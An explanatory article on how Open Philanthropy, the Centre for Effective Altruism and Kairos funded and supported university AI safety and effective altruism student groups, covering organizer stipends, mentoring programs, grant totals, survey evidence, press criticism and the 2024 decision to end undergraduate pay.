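# Funding and support for university AI safety groups: Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Kairos

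## Student groups, their backers and CEA's support programs up to 2024

A university AI safety group is a student organization whose members study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its main activity each semester is usually a reading course. In the first weeks the organizers advertise at club fairs and sort applicants into small groups, which then meet weekly to discuss set texts. Some of the reading is technical (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) and some concerns law and policy. The organizers also put on talks and perhaps a weekend retreat, and members who want to go further try a research project. Most organizers are students, so a group that depends on two or three of them can collapse when they graduate.

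Much of the money and advice for these groups has come from a few organizations. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mostly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Capacity Building team, which pays for recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks, ran its funding for university groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a nonprofit that supports effective altruism groups and runs conferences. Kairos, a nonprofit that grew out of CEA in 2024, supports the organizers of AI safety groups.

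Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and its student groups treat AI risk as one cause among several, alongside global poverty, animal welfare and pandemics. In practice, the distinction between EA groups and AI safety groups has been unclear. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former president of Columbia University's EA group described an introductory course that moved from cost-effective charities to animals, then to existential risk, future generations and AI. He thought that students persuaded by the later weeks tended to stay while the others left, so the group ended up producing people who put AI safety first. He admitted that he was exaggerating the course and probably overrating the influence of discussion leaders, and he knew other groups only through conversations with their organizers. One commenter proposed that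 AI safety should have "its own movement, separate from EA". Another objected that this would push out people who had reached AI safety through EA reasoning.

That argument is relevant to the funding because CEA designed nearly all of its student programs for EA groups, and AI safety groups joined those programs late.

Support includes stipends, which pay organizers for their time; money for group expenses such as food, books, room hire, software and retreats; and mentoring, which puts an organizer in regular contact with someone who has already run a group. In November 2023, CEA (2023) said it usually granted an EA group $2,000 to $8,000 a year for expenses. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) reports that the team gave 52 groups a total of $122,077 between August 2023 and June 2024, or about $2,350 each.

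### Campus Specialists and the focus universities

CEA's most expensive idea was to hire people to run groups full time. It had earlier paid some university organizers a year at a time through its Community Building Grants. By CEA's own account, those grants left organizers unable to plan, and some feared losing both their income and their career if they missed unclear standards. In the fall of 2021, CEA replaced the university part of the grants with the Campus Specialist program.

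CEA would employ a Campus Specialist for at least two years at a "focus university", one of the top universities it had chosen to concentrate on. Someone with no work experience would start on $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States or £42,200 to £46,300 in Britain, and could spend 30% of their hours on other projects. Students who had not graduated could take a paid internship, part time during the term or full time in a break. The job was to build a "Campus Centre", a mature group with an office and several full-time staff. CEA wanted at least a dozen of these by 2024, each helping at least eight people a year start careers working on what it saw as the world's most important problems. Centers could take forms other than a general EA club, and CEA suggested, among other things, a bootcamp in AI safety and machine learning.

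The case for spending so much on a few campuses rested partly on an Open Philanthropy survey of 217 people whom it expected to have unusually valuable careers. By the survey's scoring, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55% of the impact from groups of any kind. CEA then gave an example of a center that produces ten highly engaged alumni in a year, each of whom adds $2 million of value annually over a 40-year career. At a discount rate of 20%, that comes to about $80 million in present value. CEA conceded that the true figure was lower, perhaps several times lower, because some of those people would have found similar work anyway. The estimate also depends heavily on the $2 million figure, which is an assumption. Because the survey sampled people whom Open Philanthropy already rated highly, it is much better evidence of where such people came from than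 of what another paid organizer would add.

The program lasted less than a year. Joan Gass, then head of CEA's Groups team, wrote the closing notice in 2022. Her profile in The Org, a staff directory, lists her as a former managing director and head of groups at CEA. Her main reason for closing the program was that her team had tried to serve focus universities, new university groups, and city and national groups, which each wanted something different. Demand for basic services at the focus universities had more than tripled in a year. In roughly the second half of 2021, the staff assessed over 50 funding applications and answered 200 requests for calls. Gass was spending much of her time hiring when she thought she should have been on campuses.

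CEA also doubted that it was offering the right kind of support. Organizers had asked for more management and job security, but weekly remote calls with a manager helped less than CEA had hoped. Some of its staff preferred work that seemed to belong elsewhere, including direct AI safety field-building. Gass also worried that if CEA appeared to be in charge of the whole field of student groups, other people might not try their own projects, and she saw some evidence that this had already happened.

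A January 2022 survey supported the decision. CEA asked full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate 13 kinds of help from CEA and eight kinds from others on a scale from 1 to 7. The others included the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops and advised organizers, and Lightcone, which had hosted a winter retreat. CEA's services averaged 4.2 and the others' averaged 5.1. One-to-one calls with CEA staff were rated 3.8, compared with 4.7 for calls with the Global Challenges Project. The gap was smaller among attendees of a January summit, who mostly ran younger groups and gave CEA's services an average of 4.8 and the others' 5.4.

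CEA cautioned against reading too much into these scores. It had divided its own services more finely than other people's, which may have lowered the scores of individual items. Some of its retreats had been aimed at less involved organizers, so full-timers had little reason to value them. A service can also have a low average because it is very useful to a few people and easy for the rest to ignore. The sample was also small. Dividing the summed scores CEA published (246 points for its own services, 201 for the others) by the averages suggests about 59 ratings across CEA's 13 items and 39 across the other eight, or about five per item. A gap of 0.9 points among so few people is weak evidence about the quality of anyone's services, although these were the people the program existed to serve.

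CEA directed organizers who wanted to be paid to two fellowships that Open Philanthropy had just launched. It insisted that the change was tactical and not a judgment on the value of the work. It kept the city and national grants and its program for new university groups.

### The University Group Accelerator Program

The University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP) was much cheaper per group. It worked remotely and aimed to help a couple of interested students build a working, mid-sized club within a semester. CEA designed it for EA groups, not AI safety groups. The EA clubs it started ran an introductory course on effective altruism, and CEA required mentors to have organized an EA group themselves.

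McCurdy, Pijpers and colleagues explained in *CEA's University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP)* (2023) that students could apply to the program if their university had no EA group or had one that needed reviving. CEA recommended finding a co-organizer but accepted people working alone. Each accepted organizer got a mentor, whom CEA matched to the group by experience and strengths. The two met weekly while the group was recruiting for its first course and every two weeks for the rest of the semester, for 15 weeks by default. CEA supplied a sample semester plan, an outreach handbook, and training for organizers and discussion leaders. The plan led up to the group's first introductory course, which organizers call a fellowship or seminar. Some participants also went to a retreat after the semester.

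CEA also offered organizers a stipend, which in November 2023 it listed as $1,500 each per semester for five to seven hours of work a week, or roughly $14 to $20 an hour over 15 weeks. CEA told anyone working longer hours to apply to Open Philanthropy instead.

UGAP grew fast. When Gass closed the focus university program, she contrasted it with UGAP, which had just supported 32 groups and received a rating of 9.1 out of 10. A call for the next round gave CEA's count for the previous semester as 30 groups on five continents. The team received so many inquiries for the fall of 2022 that it added a two-week starter program with a kickoff session, workshops and one meeting with a mentor. Of the 81 groups that took part, 56 went on to UGAP.

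CEA did not repeat the experiment. Mentors were screening UGAP applicants while advising them, and some organizers felt as if they were in a job interview. Two new staff members were still learning the work, deadlines slipped, and printed materials arrived late. Existing groups found the kickoff repetitive. CEA also thought it had encouraged a few students to start a group before they knew enough about effective altruism to run one. It still did not believe it had grown too quickly. It reasoned that mistakes are easier to notice than the good a smaller program would have missed.

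UGAP's main program that fall was its largest documented round. CEA counted 63 groups and 112 organizers, 104 of whom received a stipend. The 58 organizers who answered rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.04 out of 10 on average. Pijpers, McCurdy and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Retrospective* that the program, including the retreat, took their team the equivalent of about 0.9 of a full-time post.

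It is harder to say whether UGAP changed what happened on campus. Twenty organizers answered a question about what their semester would have looked like without it. In overlapping categories, 10 said it would have been the same or very similar, 11 would still have run a course, six would not have run one, and three would not have been organizers. Nearly all said they would have felt less supported or less confident, so mentoring may have mattered more for morale than for whether the group existed, at least among those who replied.

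The team also asked how many members had become "highly engaged" in effective altruism that semester. Organizers at 27 groups reported 55 to 66. The team thought organizers overcounted and guessed that 15 to 25 of these people would not have become highly engaged without a group. The team was skeptical of this measure, which estimates the effect of having a group rather than the effect of UGAP. Some of the reported successes led toward AI safety. For example, one organizer said that a co-organizer and two course members were starting an AI safety hub in their city.

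Pijpers and colleagues were less sure about the stipends. Participants named them, along with mentoring and the resource guide, among the most valuable parts of the program. But the staff wondered whether the organizers who valued the money were the ones they most wanted to support, and suggested making stipends opt-in or dependent on need. If all 104 stipends in the fall of 2022 were paid at the later rate of $1,500, they cost $156,000, more than CEA gave to EA groups for expenses in the whole following academic year.

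### The Organiser Support Programme

About a fifth of the organizers in that fall round had more experience than UGAP assumed, and some of them told CEA that parts of the program weren't useful to them. By early 2023, the team had begun piloting a separate Organiser Support Programme (OSP) for more experienced organizers. UGAP had supported over 200 organizers by June 2023, and CEA reported that the two programs together had more than 100 people per round that year.

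In late 2023 the team merged UGAP into OSP to cut overhead. It also stopped guaranteeing stipends to organizers of new groups because it believed the money could do more elsewhere. CEA's public funding guide of November 17, 2023 still listed the $1,500 stipend, with a warning that stipends might end, and another UGAP round was expected in the fall of 2024. A year later, in *Launch & Grow Your University Group* (2024), Pijpers and colleagues on the CEA Groups Team told students starting a group from scratch to apply directly to OSP. They also asked anyone who wouldn't apply without a stipend to contact them.

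OSP was shorter and gave less support by default. According to CEA, it offered three weeks of mentoring before the semester began, along with workshops and templates. Many participants kept their mentor for the rest of the term. The table below includes only the rounds for which the team published comparable figures. The OSP rows combine new and established groups and count those accepted.

| Round | Groups | Organizers | Organizers with a stipend |
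|---|---|---|---|
| UGAP, fall 2022 | 63 | 112 | 104 |
| UGAP, spring 2023 | 27 | 42 | 33 |
| OSP, spring 2024 | 63 | 98 | none |
| OSP, fall 2024 | 66 | 97 | none |

In 2024, CEA counted 189 OSP organizers from 34 countries, who gave the program an average likelihood-to-recommend score of 9.1. Students evidently still took part after the stipends ended. It's less clear whether ending them changed who applied, since students who needed the money may not appear in the figures.

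A small team ran these programs. Jessica McCurdy led it through UGAP's growth, with Joris Pijpers and Jake McKinnon, and Jesse Rothman also worked on the starter program. In November 2023 McCurdy became CEA's head of groups and Pijpers took over the university team. Alex Dial and Jemima Jones joined as full-time staff in May 2024, and Sam Robinson, a former intern, worked as a contractor. The team's total cost is not public. When a reader asked about it in November 2024, Pijpers replied that staff and group expenses were probably the largest items, followed by retreats, internships and payments to mentors. In December he wrote that he had not yet got to the question.

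By then CEA had also resumed supporting groups at the universities it had handed over in 2022. In July 2024 it began a pilot with 15 organizers at ten of them, including Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. The pilot offered earlier mentoring and a retreat, but no salaried posts. McCurdy wrote in a forum comment that CEA did not plan to restart the Campus Specialist program but was looking at the parts of it that organizers had liked, such as retreats. CEA still had a similar ambition, which was to have at least ten outstanding groups by June 2027, each producing eight or more highly engaged people a year.

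Most of this did not extend to AI safety groups. CEA tried mentoring their organizers in a branch of OSP, and Kairos took over that branch in August 2024. CEA had made a few one-off grants to AI safety groups before it had a policy, but by November 2023 it had agreed with Open Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy would fund their expenses. An EA group could still use CEA's money for its own AI safety reading course, which CEA's *Group Support Grants* continues to allow. A separate AI safety group had to apply to the University Organizer Fellowship.

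## Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship and its grants to campus groups

Open Philanthropy launched the University Organizer Fellowship in 2022, as CEA was giving up its focus universities. The fellowship provided only funding, paying organizers for their time and covering their groups' running costs. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* gives its closing date as July 22, 2025. Kairos then took over funding most AI safety groups.

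Anyone could apply, student or not, from any university in any country. Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained the fellowship in August 2022 and invited a much wider range of groups than CEA's closed program had served. Groups could focus on AI safety, existential risk, forecasting, rationality or longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. EA groups remained eligible, even those concerned mainly with present-day problems. A separate, more selective Century Fellowship offered people early in their careers, including some full-time organizers, two years of support worth over $100,000 a year.

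Open Philanthropy planned to refer organizers to CEA's UGAP, the Global Challenges Project or EA Cambridge for mentoring and retreats, which it did not offer itself. It paid for some of this help separately. For example, Good Ventures lists a grant of $441,000 to the Global Challenges Project for student workshops on risks from AI and biotechnology. Bergal named several jobs that nobody was clearly responsible for, such as writing good materials for groups outside EA, guiding new organizers in person at the start of the year, and finding people to start new groups. These gaps probably hurt AI safety groups more than EA groups, which already had CEA's handbooks and mentors.

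Until August 2022, organizers could also apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the EA community. That month the fund stopped taking applications from any university group eligible for the fellowship, whether or not it was an EA group. The fund had been short of staff for months, and its managers agreed with Bergal that student organizers have an outsized effect on their community. They thought a funder with more time for strategy should choose them. They said they were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy and had done little strategic thinking of their own about student groups.

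The fund would still consider paying for a student's own training, a laptop, or a retreat shared by several groups. It would also consider groups that the fellowship would not take, such as one devoted to global health, though no such group had ever applied.

The managers expected the change to have drawbacks. Their own grantees had monthly check-ins, which the fellowship would not provide. One funder would be making more of the decisions, so errors of judgment would be more likely to repeat from grant to grant. Some applicants might also feel they had more to lose by applying to Open Philanthropy, since it made so many other funding decisions. CEA kept paying stipends at new EA groups for about another year, but AI safety organizers who wanted to be paid now had few places to apply besides Open Philanthropy.

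### Pay and conditions

Open Philanthropy published at least two undated versions of its terms. The earlier version includes a top undergraduate rate of $80,000, which the Washington Post reported in July 2023. The later version mentions CEA's Organiser Support Programme, which began as a pilot in early 2023. It still offers pay to undergraduates, so it predates the December 2024 change.

| | Earlier terms (in use by July 2023) | Later terms (2023 or 2024) |
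|---|---|---|
| Full time, US | $45,000–$80,000 a year for undergraduates, $60,000–$95,000 for others | from $5,500–$7,000 a month |
| Full time, UK | £31,800–£47,800 a year for undergraduates, £35,800–£55,900 for others | from £4,000–£5,000 a month |
| Part time, US | a share of the full-time rate | $21–$27 an hour for undergraduates, $25–$32 for others |
| Part time, UK | a share of the full-time rate | £15–£19 an hour for undergraduates, £18–£23 for others |
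| Group expenses | commonly $2,000–$40,000 a year | the same |

Full-time organizers in the United States also received $10,000 a year for health insurance, and the earlier terms added $4,050 to cover the tax on it. Under the later terms, full-time organizers whose work required technical expertise could get up to 25% more.

The annual salaries are a poor guide to what students earned, because most grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. At the later rates, an American undergraduate who worked 10 hours a week for a 15-week semester would have received $3,150 to $4,050. That is still more per hour than CEA's stipend for new groups. Over a 2,080-hour working year, the earlier undergraduate salaries amount to about $22 to $38 an hour, so the later terms cut the top of the range considerably.

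Fellows were not employees and usually received the money as a lump sum. They could spend up to 10% of their paid time learning non-introductory material, for example by reading machine learning papers. Group leaders could request pay for colleagues who worked less than 10 hours a week. Applicants didn't need experience, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer them within six weeks.

### How Open Philanthropy chose organizers

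Bergal's four main criteria were that organizers be truth-seeking and open-minded, understand their group's subject or know where their understanding was weak, have enough social skill that people would not find them highly off-putting, and genuinely care about the group. She listed ambition, conscientiousness, friendliness and good strategic judgment as nice to have.

She suspected that she felt more strongly than others in the field about putting truth-seeking first. She thought an ambitious organizer with a weak grasp of the subject could be riskier than an unambitious one, because the ambitious organizer misrepresents important ideas to more people, puts off promising students, and has more influence on the community's culture. When a reader asked whether she would rather have organizers become more ambitious or more truth-seeking, she chose truth-seeking and said it did not feel close,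 partly because EA organizers had recently heard so much encouragement to be ambitious. She did wish that people running local rationality groups were more ambitious.

Similarly, she thought most groups would do better with a small core of members who discussed the subject in depth than with constant recruiting, although she accepted that outreach was worth a lot of time early in the year.

Bergal relaxed the standards on truth-seeking and understanding for some organizers, such as those whose stronger colleagues wanted them there, or those who handled logistics and rarely dealt with students. She was also more lenient with groups far from any EA hub, where the ideas were less familiar and a better organizer was unlikely to appear soon.

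By the time of the announcement, Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly, or 60%. Later that month, the EA Infrastructure Fund put Open Philanthropy's acceptance rate at about 68% and its own, for university grants, at just under 85%. The gap suggests that Open Philanthropy had a higher bar, but the two funders may have had different applicants. Bergal acknowledged that her bar might have been too high, if weaker organizers do less harm than she feared, or so low that she had already funded too many people.

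### The case for AI safety groups

Zabel argued for funding groups that were not about effective altruism. She thought most people working on long-term risks had arrived through EA-style philosophical reasoning and had then put great effort into building the same path for others. She doubted that anyone starting afresh with a convincing account of the danger from AI would choose that path as the best way to recruit. She thought they would probably explain the danger directly to the people most likely to care about it.

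She also thought many people didn't need the philosophy, because most already feel that human extinction would be terrible and would see preventing it as good if it might plausibly happen within a century. As evidence, she cited the number of fantasy and science fiction stories about saving the world. Their number shows that the idea is familiar, but it is weak evidence that students will change careers over it. Her comparison with global health and farm animal welfare is more persuasive, since both causes had long drawn in valuable people who were not committed to EA.

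Other students might accept EA reasoning but get little from a general EA group because they wanted to study one subject. Zabel believed groups were strongest when their organizers knew and cared about the topic, so funding more kinds of group would allow more strong ones to form. She also thought EA's associations with cost-effectiveness and global poverty could confuse people. For example, paying student organizers well looks odder in a movement about using money efficiently than in a field close to the highly paid technology industry.

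Bergal added that few such groups existed, so trying them would be especially informative. She singled out the Harvard AI Safety Team as a promising new effort. She and Zabel had little evidence from AI safety groups, and their figures came almost entirely from EA groups.

### What the credit surveys measured

Zabel reported that survey respondents gave EA groups 6 to 7% of the total credit they gave to EA and related sources for putting them on their career path. Student groups accounted for two thirds to three quarters of that share, which works out to about 4 to 5% of the total.

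The figures almost certainly come from the 2020 survey of 217 people that CEA had used to justify its focus universities. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, gave university groups 64% of the credit that went to all groups, or 76% when weighted towards the people whose careers Open Philanthropy valued most highly. Of the respondents, 155 had some contact with a local group. A fair number had founded or run the group they credited, and some said that running it was an important part of how it affected them.

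The 4 to 5% is a share only of the credit that went to EA and related sources, such as organizations, books and online writing. It excludes any credit due to parents, teachers and ordinary university courses. Whether it justified the spending depends on what the groups cost and on the value of the careers in question. Zabel said Open Philanthropy had estimated this but found the estimates hard to share, partly because they included sensitive judgments about people's work.

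Self-reported credit is reasonable evidence that a group played some part in someone's path, but it can't show what the person would have done without the group. It also leaves out people whom a group bored or put off. Open Philanthropy chose the respondents with help from advisers, some of whom worked at organizations the survey asked about, and paid each respondent $200. The 89% response rate limits nonresponse bias but not bias in who was invited. On average, respondents first heard of EA ideas in 2015, so the results mostly describe student groups as they were years before the fellowship.

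A later survey has some of the same problems. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reported that 82 of 329 respondents (25%) to a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey listed a university group among the four most important influences on their careers. This was the largest share for any influence, followed by 20% for the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. The question was broader than the one about EA sources, because respondents could write in anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. The 25% is not comparable with the 4 to 5%, and it does not mean that groups had become more influential.

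Bergal warned that some respondents had come through organizations that do this kind of recruiting, and that a survey from Open Philanthropy might have primed them to think of its grantees. The answers mainly reflected influences from 2020 to 2022, and her published results did not separate EA groups from AI safety groups.

She also collected stories, partly cherry-picked by her own admission, from people whose work she considered valuable. Two concern the Harvard AI Safety Team. Adam Kaufman joined its reading group, met Buck Shlegeris at a retreat for the Harvard and MIT groups, and later went to work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Gabriel Wu, who became the Harvard group's director and then joined OpenAI, said that students there had pushed him to apply for programs. These stories make it more plausible that an AI safety group can change someone's career, but they can't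 show how often that happens.

### Dangers the funder foresaw

Zabel worried that higher pay would attract people who did not share Open Philanthropy's goals. She did not object in principle to people doing good work for the money, but a student group's achievements are hard to measure and her team had little time for checking, so an organizer's motives mattered more than in a job with clear results. An organizer motivated by money might also leave for a better offer or quietly use the group for something else. However, she had heard many anecdotes of low pay putting off promising people. She hoped her team's recent growth would help it identify applicants who were only pretending to share its goals.

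She also considered whether the money would do more good elsewhere. She was fairly confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than middling. The raise costs $4,500 a year for an organizer who works 10 hours a week for 30 weeks. If it had that effect, Open Philanthropy would pay $90,000 for each additional very strong group, or several times as much at groups with several paid organizers.

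The five points were an assumption, and Zabel called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years. She took the large differences between universities as a sign that organizer quality matters a great deal. Rose had cautioned that the most successful groups were also much older than many of the others, which could explain some of the difference. Universities also vary in the students they admit.

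Generous pay could also look frivolous to outsiders. Zabel answered that Open Philanthropy would rather explain unusual decisions than avoid them for fear of disapproval, and that this had worked fairly well so far, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most to its goals.

Bergal said she had no great response to the concern about thin support, beyond confidence that her team would catch up or could help others who were able to do the work. The team was new to this work and had assigned fewer people to it than CEA had, so she expected slow decisions and serious early mistakes. In 2026 she still thought that this kind of recruiting could do harm, for instance by misrepresenting ideas to wide audiences or giving influence to the wrong people, but her best guess was that the good had substantially outweighed the harm.

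### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.87 million to members of the fellowship between 2022 and April 2024. The fellows worked with groups in more than 100 places, from Harvard and Oxford to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, an average of less than $60,000 per place over roughly two years. The total covers all kinds of groups, and Open Philanthropy did not publish separate figures for EA and AI safety groups, so the share that went to AI safety groups is unknown.

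A few campuses received much more through grants to organizations. The main recipient was the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs AI safety education around Harvard and MIT. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists $1.17 million in October 2024 alone for the running costs of the two universities' AI safety groups. In London, the nonprofit Arcadia Impact received combined funding for EA and AI safety groups, according to Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact*. The University of Chicago received a grant for a summer research program, which is not a student group but recruits from the same students.

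| Recipient | Purpose | Sum | Date | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBAI | Outreach and education for Harvard students | $550,000 | November 2023 | Good Ventures |
| CBAI | Running costs and office of MIT AI Alignment | $612,470 | December 2023 | Good Ventures |
| CBAI | Running costs of the Harvard and MIT groups | $1,170,000 | October 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Arcadia Impact | EA and AI safety groups at four London universities, and a coworking space | $405,254 | November 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
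| University of Chicago | Student research on AI and other existential risks | $244,728 | May 2025 | Good Ventures |

Open Philanthropy also gave CBAI $151,678 to lease an office for the Harvard group. With the three CBAI grants in the table, that brings the money for the Harvard and MIT groups to about $2.48 million, more than 40% of what the fellowship had paid out by April 2024.

CBAI received other grants that only partly concerned the two groups. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* describes a $387,741 grant for outreach and education, including support for both. Two more Open Philanthropy grants, totaling $284,629, paid for machine learning bootcamps and a student research program at Harvard and MIT. Open Philanthropy also gave CBAI $66,950 to run a workshop for AI safety organizers and $78,000 to run another in 2024. Longterm Wiki's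 *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists a $140,000 grant to CBAI in May 2025 for a conference that Harvard's AI safety students were organizing with the university's Berkman Klein Center.

### Press criticism and the reply

The optics problem Zabel had foreseen arose in July 2023, when the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku described wealthy donors "recruiting an army of elite college students" to put rogue AI ahead of other threats. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a talent pipeline, that student leaders were paid up to $80,000 a year, and that group expenses could reach $100,000. At Stanford, medical professor Steve Luby and university fellow Paul Edwards, who taught a class on human extinction together, had received more than $1.5 million to start the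 Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which sponsored a student group.

Tiku's main example was Gabriel Mukobi, who had founded Stanford AI Alignment in 2022. Mukobi had come to AI safety through Stanford's EA club, but he didn't mention EA in the email advertising his group's for-credit seminar. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses. The group was close to what Zabel had hoped for, one that could interest students in AI risk without first persuading them of effective altruism. Tiku also quoted Mukobi's plan to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect the group's reputation.

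Some critics objected to the subject itself. Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Ethical AI at Google, said that "the conversation is just hijacked", and she and other AI ethicists argued that the movement drew attention away from existing harms such as discriminatory mortgage algorithms. Edwards, who had himself received Open Philanthropy funding, made the narrower criticism that students were learning from online forums where comments served as a kind of peer review and academic experts had little involvement.

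Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine told Tiku that algorithmic racism deserved a strong response but came from the same problem as the larger risks, AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. He said Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the speculative risks partly because others were neglecting them.

In a comment on the forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee said the half billion dollars was a fair figure for eight years of spending on AI if it included EA and existential risk work, but less than 5% had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. That would be less than about $25 million. The employee said the $80,000 was for someone taking a year off to organize full time in an expensive city, and most grants were far smaller. As an example of a typical budget, the employee cited an American group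 that spent about $7,500: $2,800 on food, $1,500 on books, $200 on software and $3,000 on a retreat.

The reply is convincing about the pay of ordinary organizers, and Open Philanthropy's own terms support it. The typical budget was a less reliable guide to later grants. Within six months, Open Philanthropy had awarded $550,000 for AI safety outreach at Harvard and $612,470 for the MIT group. The employee also did not address Edwards's complaint about scholarship. Stanford was by then responding to it in its own way, with a course on alignment that a postdoctoral fellow would teach in the computer science department.

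## The December 2024 decision to separate the two kinds of group and stop paying undergraduates

In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Eli Rose (2024) announced on December 10, 2024 that Open Philanthropy would stop offering stipends to undergraduates in both EA and AI safety groups. From January, EA groups would apply to CEA for money, while AI safety groups would stay with Open Philanthropy. The Washington Post had written about student stipends seventeen months earlier, but Rose did not cite the coverage as a reason.

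Organizers could still apply for stipends until December 31, and Open Philanthropy expected most of those grants to last until the end of the academic year. The announcement originally ended stipends for all students. On January 21, 2025, Rose corrected it to keep them for graduate students running non-EA groups, and called the omission an oversight. Rose thought that paying graduate students was less unusual than paying undergraduates, and that graduate students gave up more, on average, by spending time on a group.

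CEA explained its part in the handover in *What do Open Philanthropy's recent changes mean for university group organizers?* (2024). That summer, it had taken over paying the only two full-time EA organizers, and it had no open application for more.

| | Before the change | EA groups from January 2025 | AI safety groups from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group expenses | Open Philanthropy, and also CEA for EA groups | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
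| Undergraduates' time | Open Philanthropy | neither | neither |
| Graduate students' part-time work | Open Philanthropy | neither | Open Philanthropy |
| Full-time organizers | Open Philanthropy; CEA for two EA organizers from summer 2024 | CEA, for the same two | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy also now said that requests for group expenses were commonly $2,000 to $10,000 a year, though some larger groups needed more. The earlier range had gone up to $40,000. The hourly rates for graduate students did not change.

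Some groups fitted neither category. Saul Munn, a commenter on Rose's post, asked what would happen to forecasting, biosecurity and rationality clubs. The revised terms covered forecasting and biosecurity but did not mention rationality. When the whole program closed in July 2025, Coefficient Giving named no new funder for groups outside EA and AI safety. In mid-2026 CEA had no dedicated support for biosecurity groups, so a member of its groups team was offering in a personal capacity to help students start them, as Sharma explained in *Launch a biosecurity group on your campus*.

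### Whether Open Philanthropy was moving away from effective altruism

Rose's reasons for the handover were mostly administrative. The GCR Capacity Building team was making grants in more areas than in 2022, and student groups took an unusual amount of effort to fund well. CEA already mentored the groups' organizers and ran retreats for them, so it knew much more than Open Philanthropy about what was happening on campuses. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been "an okay home" for the program but was not set up to be an excellent one.

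Rose also connected the handover indirectly to Good Ventures' wish to focus on fewer strategies, but wrote that Good Ventures was not leaving EA student groups. Rose added that neither change reflected a lower opinion of student groups, which recent evaluations suggested were often very good at moving graduates into jobs that help others.

The evidence mostly supports Rose's account. CEA had run a similar program before 2022, and because Open Philanthropy had funded CEA for years, some of the money could still come from Open Philanthropy. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy handed over the AI safety groups too. That suggests it wanted to stop making small grants to any student groups, and that the EA groups were handed over first because CEA was ready to take them. Kairos was only a few months old in December 2024.

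CEA had its own reasons for wanting distinct EA groups. In *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (2024), it said it wanted "principles-first" groups, which are not attached to any cause and let students compare several causes before choosing one. It thought single-cause groups were already flourishing at many universities.

Even so, the split left EA groups worse off. An AI safety group could still get funding for graduate organizers and flexible money for expenses, while an EA group had to keep within CEA's limits for each type of expense and could not get CEA to pay any part-time organizer. By July 2026, a commenter on alejoacelas's *Maybe do the thing you wish CEA would do* (2026) was contrasting "overwhelming sums" for AI safety with the difficulty of funding general EA groups, and believed that Open Philanthropy had lost much of its interest in building the EA community. This is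 one person's impression and conflicts with what Rose had said, but it fits the difference in what the two kinds of group could apply for.

### The evidence on stipends

Rose called the decision to end undergraduate stipends "tough and non-obvious". Open Philanthropy had surveyed organizers it funded and found that, on average, stipends increased their motivation, the hours they worked and how effective they thought they were. Rose described this effect as substantive but not enormous, though a few organizers could not have organized at all without the money.

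The same organizers said people on campus often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends. Some organizers were reluctant to mention them to other students. Rose also noted that student groups in other fields rarely paid undergraduates for part-time organizing.

Rose did not publish the number of respondents, the questions or the size of the effect. The size of the effect matters most, because the value of a stipend depends on how much work it adds. At the final rates for American undergraduates, $21 to $27 an hour, an organizer working 10 hours a week for 30 weeks would receive $6,300 to $8,100. That is about three times what CEA gave the average EA group for expenses in 2023–24. If the organizer would otherwise have done nothing, each additional hour cost $21 to $27. If the organizer would have worked seven hours a week unpaid, the stipend added only 90 hours over the year,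 at $70 to $90 each. "Substantive but not enormous" could describe many effect sizes between these two cases.

The survey is also weak evidence about reputation. Its respondents had accepted the money and were reporting what other students thought. The sample would have excluded students who avoided a group because its leaders were paid, and students who could not afford to start one.

Rose justified the decision as "spending weirdness points wisely". An audience will tolerate only so much strangeness, so an organizer who already has to explain unusual ideas about AI should not have to defend a stipend too. Rose cited an earlier post by George Rosenfeld, later a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who had found that defending EA spending took up much of his first conversations about the movement. EA organizations spent more freely when Rosenfeld wrote, but Rose thought the problem remained on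 a smaller scale. Retreats, food and sometimes offices were also unusual at some universities, but Rose considered them better value than stipends.

The decision reversed part of Zabel's 2022 position, which was to explain unusual spending rather than avoid it. Rose's summary of the survey is the closest thing to a published result of the experiment with higher pay. It suggests that the pay partly achieved what Zabel hoped and that Open Philanthropy stopped it mainly because of how it looked.

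### The dispute over stipends

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, objected to that. He thought Open Philanthropy was choosing less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal, which would waste money. He also thought organizers would have more trouble explaining themselves. A paid organizer could defend the stipend as cost-effective, but an unpaid one would have to say that paying organizers made sense by the club's own principles and that the funder had stopped because people found it weird. Habryka expected this kind of reputation management to lose more respect in the long run than the stipends had.

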